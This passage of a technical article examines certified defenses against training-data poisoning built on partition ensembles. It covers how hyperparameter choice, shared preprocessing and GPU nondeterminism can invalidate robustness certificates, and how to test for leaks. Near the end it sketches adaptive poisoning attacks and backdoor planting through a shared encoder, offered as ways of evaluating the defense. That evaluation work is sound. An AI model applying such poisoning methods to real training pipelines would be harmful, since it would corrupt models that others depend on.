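The test can rule out very bad settings but will rarely separate two good ones. Suppose V is 1,000 and r is 5, and the ensemble with a rate of 0.1 gets 560 images right with a radius of 5 or more. At a rate of 10, training fails and every sub-model predicts the same class for every image, which is wrong for 900 of them. Because those votes are unanimous, this ensemble can get at most 100 images right after five edits. That is fewer than 560, so the defender can rule it out. The ensemble with a rate of 0.01 makes 310 errors, but only 100 of them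 have a radius of 5 or more. In principle it could get 900 images right after the attack, so the defender can't rule it out.

### How published work chose its settings

Levine and Feizi avoided choosing most hyperparameters on the full dataset by taking them from the 2018 paper that introduced RotNet. They made one change for handwritten digits, removing horizontal flips from the augmentation. This needed no trial because they already knew that a digit's left and right sides matter. They reported results at several values of k without picking one. A defender who repeats their comparison on new data and keeps the k with the largest median radius makes k a shared output.

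Liu and colleagues, whose CLIP-based ensembles performed well on STL10, searched much more widely. They considered 100 training lengths, five learning rates and seven sample sizes per sub-model, or 3,500 combinations, and kept the one with the largest average certified size. For STL10 and CIFAR-10, they scored the combinations on half of the official test set and reported results on the other half, so the search did not inflate the reported figures. The validation images were also outside the training set, which is the only data their attacker can alter. But the sub-models in the search were trained on that set, so the chosen combination depends on it. Their certificates therefore guarantee a stable prediction only if the defender would still choose the same combination after the attack.

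In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) chose the number of partitions, k, using data they had already poisoned. They used CIFAR-10 as a stand-in for the data that trains models in mobile networks, poisoned 20% of it, and tried different values of k. They chose 15, which kept accuracy above 80%, and then tested it with poisoning rates from 5% to 40%. The attack succeeded on fewer than 1% of its targets at poisoning rates up to 15%, but on 28% of them at a rate of 40%.

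These measurements cover only one attack and do not depend on the theorem. Fifteen partitions can certify a prediction against at most seven edits, while 5% of the training set is 2,500 images. The procedure would also be hard to copy, because a defender who doesn't know which images are poisoned cannot measure how often the attack succeeds. An attacker who controls a fifth of the data can influence the choice of k.

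### An augmentation policy searched on CIFAR-10

An experiment in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) doubled DPA's certified robustness. Wang, Levine and Feizi conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean samples to classify an input, then no defense can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N. DPA comes within a constant factor of this limit if its sub-models learn as efficiently as possible. Improving DPA therefore means finding sub-models that need less data, then using more partitions.

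To get such sub-models, they used ready-made policies from AutoAugment (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018). In AutoAugment, a small network generates a policy, which lists image operations with a probability and a strength for each. The search trains a classifier with that policy, measures its accuracy on a validation set, and uses the result to improve the next policies. After about 15,000 policies, the search merges the best five into a final policy.

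On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tried the policies that AutoAugment had found for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet. With either policy, sub-models needed half as much data to match the old accuracy. This allowed about twice as many partitions, and the ensemble withstood about twice as many edits at a similar certified accuracy. On German traffic signs, a policy found for photographs of house numbers more than tripled the number of edits the ensemble withstood. Augmentation may not account for all of the improvement, because the new sub-models also trained with a lower learning rate, smaller batches and at least three times as many passes over the data.

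The CIFAR-10 policy depends on the data the certificates cover. Cubuk and colleagues searched for it using 4,000 images drawn at random from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and DPA partitions the same 50,000 images. If a defender reran the search on every new version of the dataset, one altered image could change the policy and therefore every sub-model. The new policy would probably be similar, since the search reliably favoured colour changes on CIFAR-10, but the proof requires an identical one.

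The ImageNet policy is a control. Its search used ImageNet photographs, so no edit to CIFAR-10 can change it, and it worked about as well as the CIFAR-10 policy. The doubling therefore does not depend on having tuned the policy on the data under attack. Neither does the traffic sign result, because the search for that policy used images of house numbers.

There is also a good argument for using the CIFAR-10 policy. An attacker who tampers with a copy of CIFAR-10 today cannot change the policy, because it has been public since 2018 and comes with a standard software library, and nobody is going to repeat the search that produced it, which took 5,000 GPU hours.

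This reply is right for edits made after the search, but not for images that were already planted when the search ran.

A certificate normally covers poisoned images as long as there are no more of them than the radius allows. But if the images were in CIFAR-10 before 2018, the search for the augmentation policy may have used them, and a clean dataset might have produced a different policy. With the ImageNet policy, the certificate still covers them.

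The choice of k could also depend on the training data. Wang and colleagues increased k until the new sub-models were as accurate on test images as the old ones. Those sub-models had learned from the CIFAR-10 training images, so an attack could have led to a different k. The published k is a constant for a defender who copies it, but if the defender repeats the matching on new data, k depends on that data.

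### Attacks on hyperparameter tuning

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied how poisoning affects the choice of regularization strength, λ. Regularization penalizes large weights, which limits how far a few samples can pull a model. Their defender picks λ to minimize the error on a trusted validation set, while the attacker designs poisoned samples to maximize the same error:

$$\min_{\lambda} \; \max_{D_p} \; L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) \quad \text{where } w^* \text{ minimizes } L(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p,\, \lambda,\, w)$$

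L is the loss, D_val the validation set, D_tr the clean training samples that remain, D_p the poisoned ones and w the model's weights. The attacker knows everything, including the validation set, but cannot change that set.

The tests used pairs of classes, such as the digits 0 and 8 or airplanes and frogs, with 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted validation images. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the training images. As the share of poison grew, the chosen λ rose and then levelled off, even though the validation set was clean. In a smaller example with 32 training points, a single poisoned point could change the best λ considerably, depending on where the attacker put it.

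This adjustment helped the defender. The error rose only moderately when λ changed in response to the poison, but much more when λ was tuned on clean data and then kept fixed. A very large fixed λ resisted the attack but made the model less accurate when there was none. This creates a conflict for a partition ensemble, because keeping λ fixed preserves the proof, but letting it change in response to the attack was the better defense in these tests.

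Choosing λ separately for each partition, using a shared trusted validation set, resolves the conflict. λ can then rise in a poisoned partition without affecting the others. Nobody seems to have tested this in an ensemble, and 500 trusted images may be hard to get when labels are scarce.

Attacks on larger choices, such as the network architecture, have had less success. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (Coalson, Wang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the data used by an architecture search algorithm. Carefully designed images with correct labels did surprisingly little harm, and randomly flipped labels did more. These results are encouraging for accuracy but do not support a certificate, because an attack that leads the search to a different, equally good architecture still changes every sub-model.

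### What private tuning can offer

In differential privacy, too, a guarantee for one training run does not cover the whole procedure. *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* (Papernot and Steinke, 2021) illustrates this with a simple classifier trained on 40 points. Adding eight outliers changed which hyperparameter setting gave the best accuracy, so anyone who saw the chosen setting could infer whether the outliers were in the data.

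Their remedy is to make every run private and to randomize the number of runs. If each run has privacy parameter ε, returning the best of a fixed number m of runs can raise the overall parameter as high as mε. If the number of runs is instead drawn from a suitable distribution, the overall parameter is only 2ε, however many runs the defender expects to make. *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) reduces privacy loss and computation further by tuning on a random subset of the data.

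Private tuning does not keep the setting the same, as DPA's proof requires, but it limits how much an attack can change the odds. Let p be the probability, on the current data, of choosing a setting whose ensemble does not predict class A with a radius of at least r. If the tuning has privacy parameter ε′, with δ = 0, then after r edits

$$\Pr[\text{prediction is not A}] \le e^{r\varepsilon'} \, p$$

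The attack can multiply the probability of choosing one of these bad settings by at most the factor shown. With any other setting, DPA's theorem guarantees A.

With ε = 0.1 for each run, ε′ is 0.2, and five edits can raise a 1% risk to at most 2.7%. With ε = 1, the bound lets five edits multiply the risk by about 22,000, which makes it useless. The defender also has to draw the random numbers after the attacker has finished, since an attacker who knows them can choose edits to suit them. Simpler repairs exist for a list of two or three settings.

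### Repairs for a choice between two settings

In another example with the same two learning rates and 50 partitions, class A wins the vote on the test input by 35 to 15 at a rate of 0.1, which gives a radius of 10, and by 33 to 17 at a rate of 0.01, which gives a radius of 8. Ties go to class A.

**The rate is chosen separately within each partition.** With a partition of 1,000 images, the defender can train at both rates on 800 of them, compare the results on the other 200, and retrain on all 1,000 at the better rate. The search is now part of the learning procedure, so the proof still holds, and a vote of 35 to 15 still gives a radius of 10. The vote works even if the sub-models use different rates.

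Choosing hyperparameters separately within each partition requires more training and makes the choice noisier. With 200 validation images and an accuracy of about 56%, as for Levine and Feizi's sub-models on CIFAR-10, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If two candidate values give similar accuracy, many partitions will end up with the worse one, but they will lose little accuracy as a result.

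**The partitions vote on one rate.** Each partition makes the same comparison, but all the sub-models then train at the rate that most partitions select. Suppose 0.1 wins by 30 to 20 and also wins ties. Five edits can at worst produce a 25 to 25 tie, which 0.1 still wins, but a sixth might overturn the choice. The prediction's radius therefore falls from 10 to 5, the smaller of the two limits. A longer list of rates would split the vote and usually lower the limit further.

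**Both ensembles have to agree.** The defender may choose the rate in any way, even on poisoned validation data, but trains both ensembles and checks both votes. Both ensembles predict A, with radii of 10 and 8, so up to eight edits cannot change the prediction, whichever rate the attack leads the defender to choose. This is the reachable-outputs condition with two possible outputs. The extra ensemble takes about 75 minutes to train at Levine and Feizi's 1.49 minutes per sub-model. The larger drawback is that inputs on which the ensembles disagree get no certificate. With Liu and colleagues' grid, 3,500 ensembles would have to agree, unless the defender could first rule most of them out.

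The last two methods work well together. If the partitions vote on the rate and the defender also trains both ensembles, the input above keeps its radius of eight edits. An input on which the ensembles disagree can still have a radius of up to five edits, because five edits cannot change the chosen rate.

The defender can also pool the votes of both ensembles instead of choosing between them. The input then gets 68 votes for A and 32 for B, a lead of 36. Each edit can change two sub-models, one at each rate, so the reach is 2 and the radius is 18/2, or 9. Pooling can certify some inputs on which the ensembles disagree. For example, votes of 35 to 15 and 22 to 28 add up to 57 to 43, which gives a radius of 3. But every answer takes twice as much computation, and sub-models trained at a poor learning rate dilute the votes of those trained at a good one.

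| Method | Edits certified for this input | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each partition chooses its own rate | 10, if the vote is again 35 to 15 | Noisy choices from little data |
| The partitions vote on one rate | 5 | The radius cannot exceed the stability of the choice |
| Both ensembles have to agree | 8 | No certificate where they disagree |
| All the sub-models vote together | 9 | Twice the computation for every answer |

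The defender must choose the number of partitions, k, before splitting the data, so k cannot be tuned separately within each partition. The defender can fix k in advance, choose it on a similar dataset that the attacker cannot alter, or train an ensemble for every candidate value. With candidates of 50 and 100, the last option requires training 150 sub-models. Both ensembles must agree, so no certified radius can exceed 25 edits, the maximum for 50 partitions.

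## Nondeterministic training and how to test for leaks

Training twice on the same partition can produce sub-models that disagree on some inputs, because training involves random choices and graphics processors (GPUs) do not always add numbers in the same order. DPA's proof requires identical partitions to produce identical sub-models. If they don't, the defender has to work out what the certificate still guarantees. Leaks also become harder to detect, because a sub-model can change even when nobody has edited any data.

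### Sorting and seeding

Levine and Feizi define the learning procedure as a function of a set, which has no order, so the sub-model must not depend on the order in which the program reads the samples. They therefore sort each partition by pixel values and then by label before training. Each sort depends only on the samples in that partition, whereas assigning images to partitions by sorted position depends on the whole training set.

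They also fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the initial weights and how it crops each image. Sub-model i uses seed i. The seeds can differ between sub-models because the proof only compares sub-model i before the attack with sub-model i after it, and both use seed i.

Levine and Feizi compared giving each sub-model its own seed with giving them all the same seed. Distinct seeds made the DPA vote more accurate in all seven settings, by between 0.02 and 0.92 percentage points. The largest difference overall was for SS-DPA on handwritten digits with 3,000 partitions, where the vote's accuracy rose from 91.6% to 93.9%, although the average sub-model's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.7% and the median radius fell from 663 label flips to 645. One explanation they offer is that identical cropping patterns make sub-models with very little data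 more prone to the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct.

### What a fixed seed does not control

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A GPU splits a long sum into parts and computes them at the same time. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the order in which the parts are added can change between runs. Some operations add each part as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on timing. Software also picks among several versions of an operation, partly by measuring which is fastest, and these versions add in different orders.

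Some GPU operations give the same result every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same bits each time. But one nondeterministic operation is enough to make a whole training run unrepeatable. PyTorch has a setting that allows only deterministic operations. Without it, using the same algorithm every time may not make training repeatable, because that algorithm can itself be nondeterministic.

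Repeating a run on different hardware is even harder. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* page, results may differ between library releases and between processor types even with identical seeds. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several causes. Some machines compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different hardware.

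Parallel data loading adds another source of variation. Programs often use several workers to read and crop images, and each worker has its own seed. The seed depends on the worker's number, according to a PyTorch forum thread, *Large differences in training runs depending on worker number*. Going from three workers to ten therefore changes the random crops.

Time limits have a similar effect. If a defender trains each sub-model for 90 seconds instead of a fixed number of steps, a sub-model gets fewer steps when the machine is busy.

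### How much the noise changes predictions

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 five times with the same initial weights, data order and augmented images. On CPUs, the five networks agreed on every test image. On GPUs, two networks disagreed on 3.7% of images on average, and their weights diverged within 100 steps. When none of these was held fixed, the average disagreement was about 8%.

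Summers and Dinneen measured a larger effect with their 14-layer network. Noise from the GPU library alone led to 10.5% disagreement, almost as much as varying every source of randomness at once (10.7%). Making only the first 50 of the 500 passes through the data deterministic barely reduced the variation, so a defender cannot save time this way. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that GPU noise outweighed the effects of initial weights and data order.

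The size of the effect depends on the network. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, predictions changed between runs on about 20% of CIFAR-10 images for a six-layer network and on fewer than 5% for an 18-layer network. The weak sub-models of a partition ensemble may therefore vary more than these full-data networks, but nobody seems to have measured this. Linear classifiers trained on fixed features should vary much less.

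Large language models are affected too. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU generation shifted the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model by up to nine percentage points. Low-precision arithmetic makes this worse. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its predicted tokens changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

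### A certificate for one training run

None of this necessarily makes a certificate false. Let ω_i be all the randomness in training sub-model i, including the seed and the timing of GPU operations. The sub-model's vote is then f(P_i, ω_i, x).

Suppose that ω_i does not depend on the data in other partitions. Now imagine training on the clean set T and on the poisoned set U with the same noise. For any fixed values of the noise,

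$$P_i^T = P_i^U \;\Rightarrow\; f(P_i^T, \omega_i, x) = f(P_i^U, \omega_i, x)$$

DPA's proof relies on this implication, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The radius computed from one run's votes therefore covers every attack of that size, as long as the noise stays the same. Kwok and colleagues make the same kind of comparison in their experiments when they copy a network, change one copy slightly, and train both with identical noise.

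The noise may depend on the sub-model's own partition. For example, an extra image in partition 37 may change the timing of the operations that train sub-model 37. This doesn't invalidate the proof, which already allows an edit in a partition to change that partition's sub-model in any way.

In the earlier example, the defender had six planted images and a radius of 10, so the prediction would have been the same if those images had been absent and every random event in training had turned out the same. The defender can conclude that the planted images did not decide the prediction.

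However, nobody can replay the exact timing of a GPU's operations, so the guarantee compares the actual run with one that nobody can carry out. If the defender retrains, the noise will be different, so the new ensemble will have its own vote counts and radius, and it may predict a different class even without an attack.

Outsiders also cannot check the claim, because an auditor who retrains the sub-models gets different weights and cannot tell whether noise or undisclosed data caused the difference. Donaghy and colleagues point out that approximate checks could miss a backdoor, since a few samples are enough to plant one. They released a language model whose training steps anyone can repeat bit for bit on several kinds of ordinary hardware. A partition ensemble is easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can retrain a single small sub-model from start to finish.

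### Noise that depends on other partitions

The argument fails if an edit in one partition can change the noise in another. Suppose a defender reserves 75 minutes to train 50 sub-models one after another, and always divides the remaining time equally among those not yet trained. Each normally gets 1.5 minutes. An attacker inserts one enormous image into the first partition, and it takes five extra minutes to open. The other 49 sub-models now share 68.5 minutes and get about 1.4 minutes each, so they train for about 7% fewer steps, and the one edit has changed all 50 sub-models.

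This is a leak even though the 49 partitions, the seeds and the learning rate are unchanged. Training each sub-model for a fixed number of steps solves the problem. A separate time limit for each sub-model doesn't fully solve it if they run side by side on one machine, because a slow partition can take computing time from the others.

A random number generator can leak in the same way. If the defender sets the seed only once, before training the first sub-model, an extra image in partition 1 may use up more random numbers, which changes the numbers every later sub-model gets. Levine and Feizi avoid this by setting a new seed for each partition.

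Data can also leak between partitions in a less obvious way, through leftover values in memory. A faulty program may read a block of memory before writing to it and pick up what an earlier computation left there. If one process trains all the sub-models, those values may come from another partition. To prevent this, PyTorch's deterministic mode fills new memory with a known value by default.

Grouping computations can also make one sub-model depend on another's partition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in services that run language models, which process several users' requests as one batch. The batch size affects how the GPU splits its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. Similarly, if a defender trains 50 sub-models in one combined computation, padded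 to the size of the largest partition, adding an image to that partition could change the order of addition for all the others.

The same effect can change votes after training. DPA's proof assumes that a trained sub-model always gives the same answer on x. If the ensemble answers many users at once, an attacker might change a few nearly undecided votes by sending extra requests, without touching the training data. Turning off batching prevents this, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues note in *LLM-42* that it severely reduces the number of requests a service can handle. Another fix is to rewrite the GPU operations so that batch size doesn't affect the order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that one such rewrite reduces the speed of matrix multiplication by about 20%.

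### What a rerun can change

A small amount of noise is unlikely to change the result of a vote with a large lead, but it can once an attacker has reduced that lead. In the 35-to-15 vote for class A, ties go to A and the radius is 10. Suppose that on retraining, each A vote has an independent 5% chance of switching to B, and B votes never switch.

Class B wins if at least 11 of the 35 votes switch. The probability is

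$$\sum_{j=11}^{35} \binom{35}{j}\, 0.05^{\,j}\, 0.95^{\,35-j} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 1.5 million. Now suppose an attacker poisons five partitions and turns their sub-models from A to B. The vote is 30 to 20, and six more switches among the remaining 30 are enough. The probability rises to 0.33%, about 5,000 times as high.

| Sub-models turned by poisoning | Further switches needed | A votes left | Chance that retraining makes B win |
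|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 35 | 0.00007% |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 0.014% |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 0.33% |
| 8 | 3 | 27 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 25 | 72% |

Ten edits cannot change the prediction if the noise stays the same, but an attack of ten edits would probably succeed in a rerun with new noise. A defender who expects to retrain should therefore claim robustness to fewer edits, such as five, and state the remaining risk.

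These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If each vote has a 10% chance of switching, the risk after five poisoned sub-models rises from 0.33% to 7%. Votes may also switch together, for example when a library update changes how every sub-model trains. But some B votes would switch to A, which lowers the risk.

A defender can reduce the noise by training several copies of each sub-model and using their majority vote. With three copies that each choose B independently 5% of the time, the majority chooses B only 0.7% of the time. The risk falls from 0.33% to about 1 in 13 million with five poisoned sub-models, and from 72% to 17% with ten. But training takes three times as long, and an edit can still change all three copies in its partition.

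### Certificates that allow random training

The defender can also estimate the risk without knowing how often each vote switches. If the noise has the same distribution whether or not the data has been poisoned, then

$$\Pr[\text{some attack of } r \text{ edits changes the result from A}] \;\le\; \Pr[\text{A does not win with a radius of at least } r]$$

The right-hand side refers to training on the current data, so the defender can estimate it by retraining the whole ensemble. If A wins with a radius of at least 5 in all of 20 runs, the defender can be 95% confident that the risk is below 14%. Showing that the risk is below 1% takes about 300 such runs.

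In the example, the right-hand side for five edits is 0.73%, the chance that six or more of the 35 votes switch. This is higher than the 0.33% in the table because the bound also covers an attacker who knows which votes will switch anyway and uses no edits on them.

Bagging trains each sub-model on a random sample of the data. Wang and Feizi note that its learning procedure may also be random and that its guarantee is probabilistic. The certificate concerns the probability that a newly trained sub-model votes for A, which is fixed for a given training set even though individual votes can vary. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, treat random learners the same way, by averaging over their internal randomness.

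An attack can affect a bagged sub-model only if its sample contains an edited item. If an attacker flips r of m labels and each sub-model uses s labels, Levine and Feizi give the probability of this as

$$1 - \binom{m-r}{s} \Big/ \binom{m}{s}$$

If 200 of 60,000 digit labels are flipped, a sub-model trained on 50 randomly chosen labels has a 15.4% chance of including at least one flipped label. Class A remains the most probable class if it leads every other class by more than twice that, or 30.8 percentage points. A partition ensemble with 50 labels per partition needs a lead of about 33.3 points, because in the worst case each of the 200 flips lands in a different one of the 1,200 partitions.

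However, the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of sub-models. Suppose 35 of 50 bagged sub-models vote for A. If A and B were equally likely, A would get 35 or more votes about once in 300 times. A defender who wants 99.9% confidence therefore can't conclude that A is the more probable class, and so can't certify any edits. With deterministic training, the same 35 to 15 vote in a partition ensemble certifies ten edits with no chance of error.

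Certificates for predicting numbers, like DPA's, require that training on the same data always yield the same model. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) states this condition and uses the median of the sub-models' outputs as the prediction. Suppose 51 sub-models estimate the price of a house, and 40 of them give at most $400,000. The median stays at or below $400,000 as long as 26 estimates do, so with disjoint partitions the defender can certify that bound against 14 edits.

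The same-noise argument also applies here. But a rerun would slightly change almost every estimate, and a sub-model that estimated $399,990 might then exceed the $400,000 limit. The defender can count the estimates close to the limit to get a rough idea of how much a rerun could change the certificate.

### A test with one extreme edit

Many leaks come from a line of code that nobody thought of as a shared step, such as the normalization that Levine and Feizi found in borrowed code. A defender can look for these leaks by making one edit and checking what else changes:

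1. Run the whole pipeline from the raw data. Save the contents of each partition, every shared output, and the weights of each sub-model.
2. Run it again without any edit, and check that everything matches bit for bit.
3. Make one extreme edit, such as inserting an all-white image, and use the hash function to find its partition.
4. Run the whole pipeline again, including steps that engineers usually do only once, such as fitting a tokenizer or choosing a learning rate.
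5. Compare the results for all the other partitions with those of the first run, bit by bit and in the order in which the pipeline produced them.

If the image belongs in partition 37, only partition 37 and its sub-model should change. The first unexpected difference shows where to look. If the other partitions contain the same images but their normalized pixels differ, the normalization is shared. If all the data match but the weights differ, the cause must be in the training, such as the number of steps or the random numbers.

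Different edits expose different leaks:

| Edit | Shared step it may expose |
|---|---|
| Insert an all-white image | Normalization constants |
| Insert a document that repeats a rare string a million times | Tokenizer |
| Insert a text that resembles many clean texts | Removal of near-duplicates |
| Flip a label in the rarest class | Class weights |
| Delete the first sample in the file | Partitions assigned by position |
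| Insert an extremely large file | Shared time limits, padding |

If a shared output changes, there may still be no leak, but the defender needs an argument like the earlier one about decision trees before using the radius.

### Why noise hides leaks

If two training runs on the same data produce different weights, comparing weights after an edit can't reveal a leak, because all the sub-models will have changed whether or not the edit affected them.

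Comparing predictions instead of weights does not solve the problem. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, GPU noise alone caused about as much disagreement as a tiny change to one initial weight. A leak that moves a normalization constant by a few millionths would probably have a similar effect. A defender with a noisy pipeline might see 10.5% disagreement between two ordinary runs and 10.6% after the edit, and conclude there is no leak.

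Engineers who debug large training runs face the same difficulty. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues note in *OpGuard* that summary measures such as the training loss are noisy and do little to show where two runs began to differ. Their tool compares the runs bit for bit.

Deterministic training is somewhat slower, and slower still if the results must match on different hardware. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, turning off the GPU library's nondeterministic operations slowed training by about 15%. The slowdown can be much greater for other networks. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that a small graph network took 0.48 seconds to train with deterministic operations and 0.18 seconds without them. In 1,000 runs without deterministic operations, training produced 1,000 different sets of weights.

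| Method | Results stay identical across | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic GPU library, in Summers and Dinneen's tests | Repeated runs on one machine | About 15% |
| Megatron Core, a system for training large models | Repeated runs with the same settings | 2% |
| CertiSum, with 4-bit numbers | Repeated runs, numbers of GPUs, and GPUs from AMD and NVIDIA | 12% to 61% |
| OPEN-1B | Ordinary processors and GPUs from NVIDIA and Apple | 5.2 to 6.8 times the usual running time |

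The last three costs come from Rhyner and colleagues' comparison. The one-edit test only requires that repeated runs on one machine match. Sub-models usually fit on a single GPU, which avoids the differences caused by splitting a model across several. If an operation has no deterministic version, the defender can run a shortened test on a CPU, where Bhojanapalli and colleagues got identical weights after 10,000 steps. The shortened test checks the data and the shared outputs, but it can miss leaks that occur only on a GPU.

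### What a passed test leaves open

A certificate covers every possible edit, but the test checks only a few. Even a small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each, so nobody can try every image an attacker might insert.

Some leaks also appear only after several edits. In the earlier example of choosing between two learning rates, a test that plants one validation image would find no leak, although planting three changes the rate for every sub-model. A test on the current dataset may also miss a leak that appears only in a slightly different one, for instance where an average lies closer to a rounding boundary. The test can therefore detect leaks, but ruling them out requires a proof.

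A defender can make that proof easier by restricting what each sub-model can read. If sub-model 37 trains in a separate process that can open only partition 37 and a short list of fixed files, any leak through the data must pass through a file on that list. The defender has to justify each listed file instead of every line of code. Separate processes on the same machine still share its computing time, so the defender must also fix the number of training steps.

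### Attacking the shared step directly

If no proof covers a shared step, the defender can still measure how well the ensemble resists attacks, but the result depends on which attacks are used. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that attackers can adapt to defenses that lack a guarantee, often with little effort. Their threat model assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge of the learning procedure and the defense. An evaluation of a shared step should make the same assumption and use an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defense.

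A standard backdoor attack is a poor test of a shared step because it isn't designed to change the shared mean, the tokenizer or the learning rate. If the attack plants only a few images, the clean sub-models outvote the poisoned ones and it fails, but its failure doesn't show that the shared step is safe.

An adaptive attack can start from the shared output and work backwards. The evaluator first keeps the clean partitions, trains ensembles with different values of the shared output, and looks for a value that overturns the prediction. The evaluator then searches for a few edits that make the pipeline produce that value, makes those edits in the raw data, and runs the whole pipeline. If the prediction changes and the number of edits is within the stated radius, the certificate was false.

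To test a choice between two learning rates, the evaluator needs only two ensembles in the first stage, and in the second searches for validation images that favour one rate. For a shared encoder, the evaluator can instead poison the encoder's training images with a known attack such as CTRL, then train all the sub-models on clean labels with that encoder. Counting the sub-models that respond to the trigger shows whether a vote offers any protection once the encoder has a backdoor.

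The evaluator should also test the effects of an edit on the shared step and on the partitions separately, by building one ensemble from the poisoned shared output and clean partitions, and another from the clean shared output and poisoned partitions. If only the first ensemble's prediction changes, the shared step is responsible, and adding more partitions is unlikely to help.

Training noise can make an ineffective attack look successful. With the 5% switching probability used above, the result of a 27-to-23 vote changes in 15% of reruns without any attack, so an evaluator who tried an ineffective attack on 100 such inputs would still see about 15 changed predictions. Deterministic training removes this problem. Without it, the evaluator has to rerun the clean pipeline as often as the poisoned one and compare how often the predictions change.
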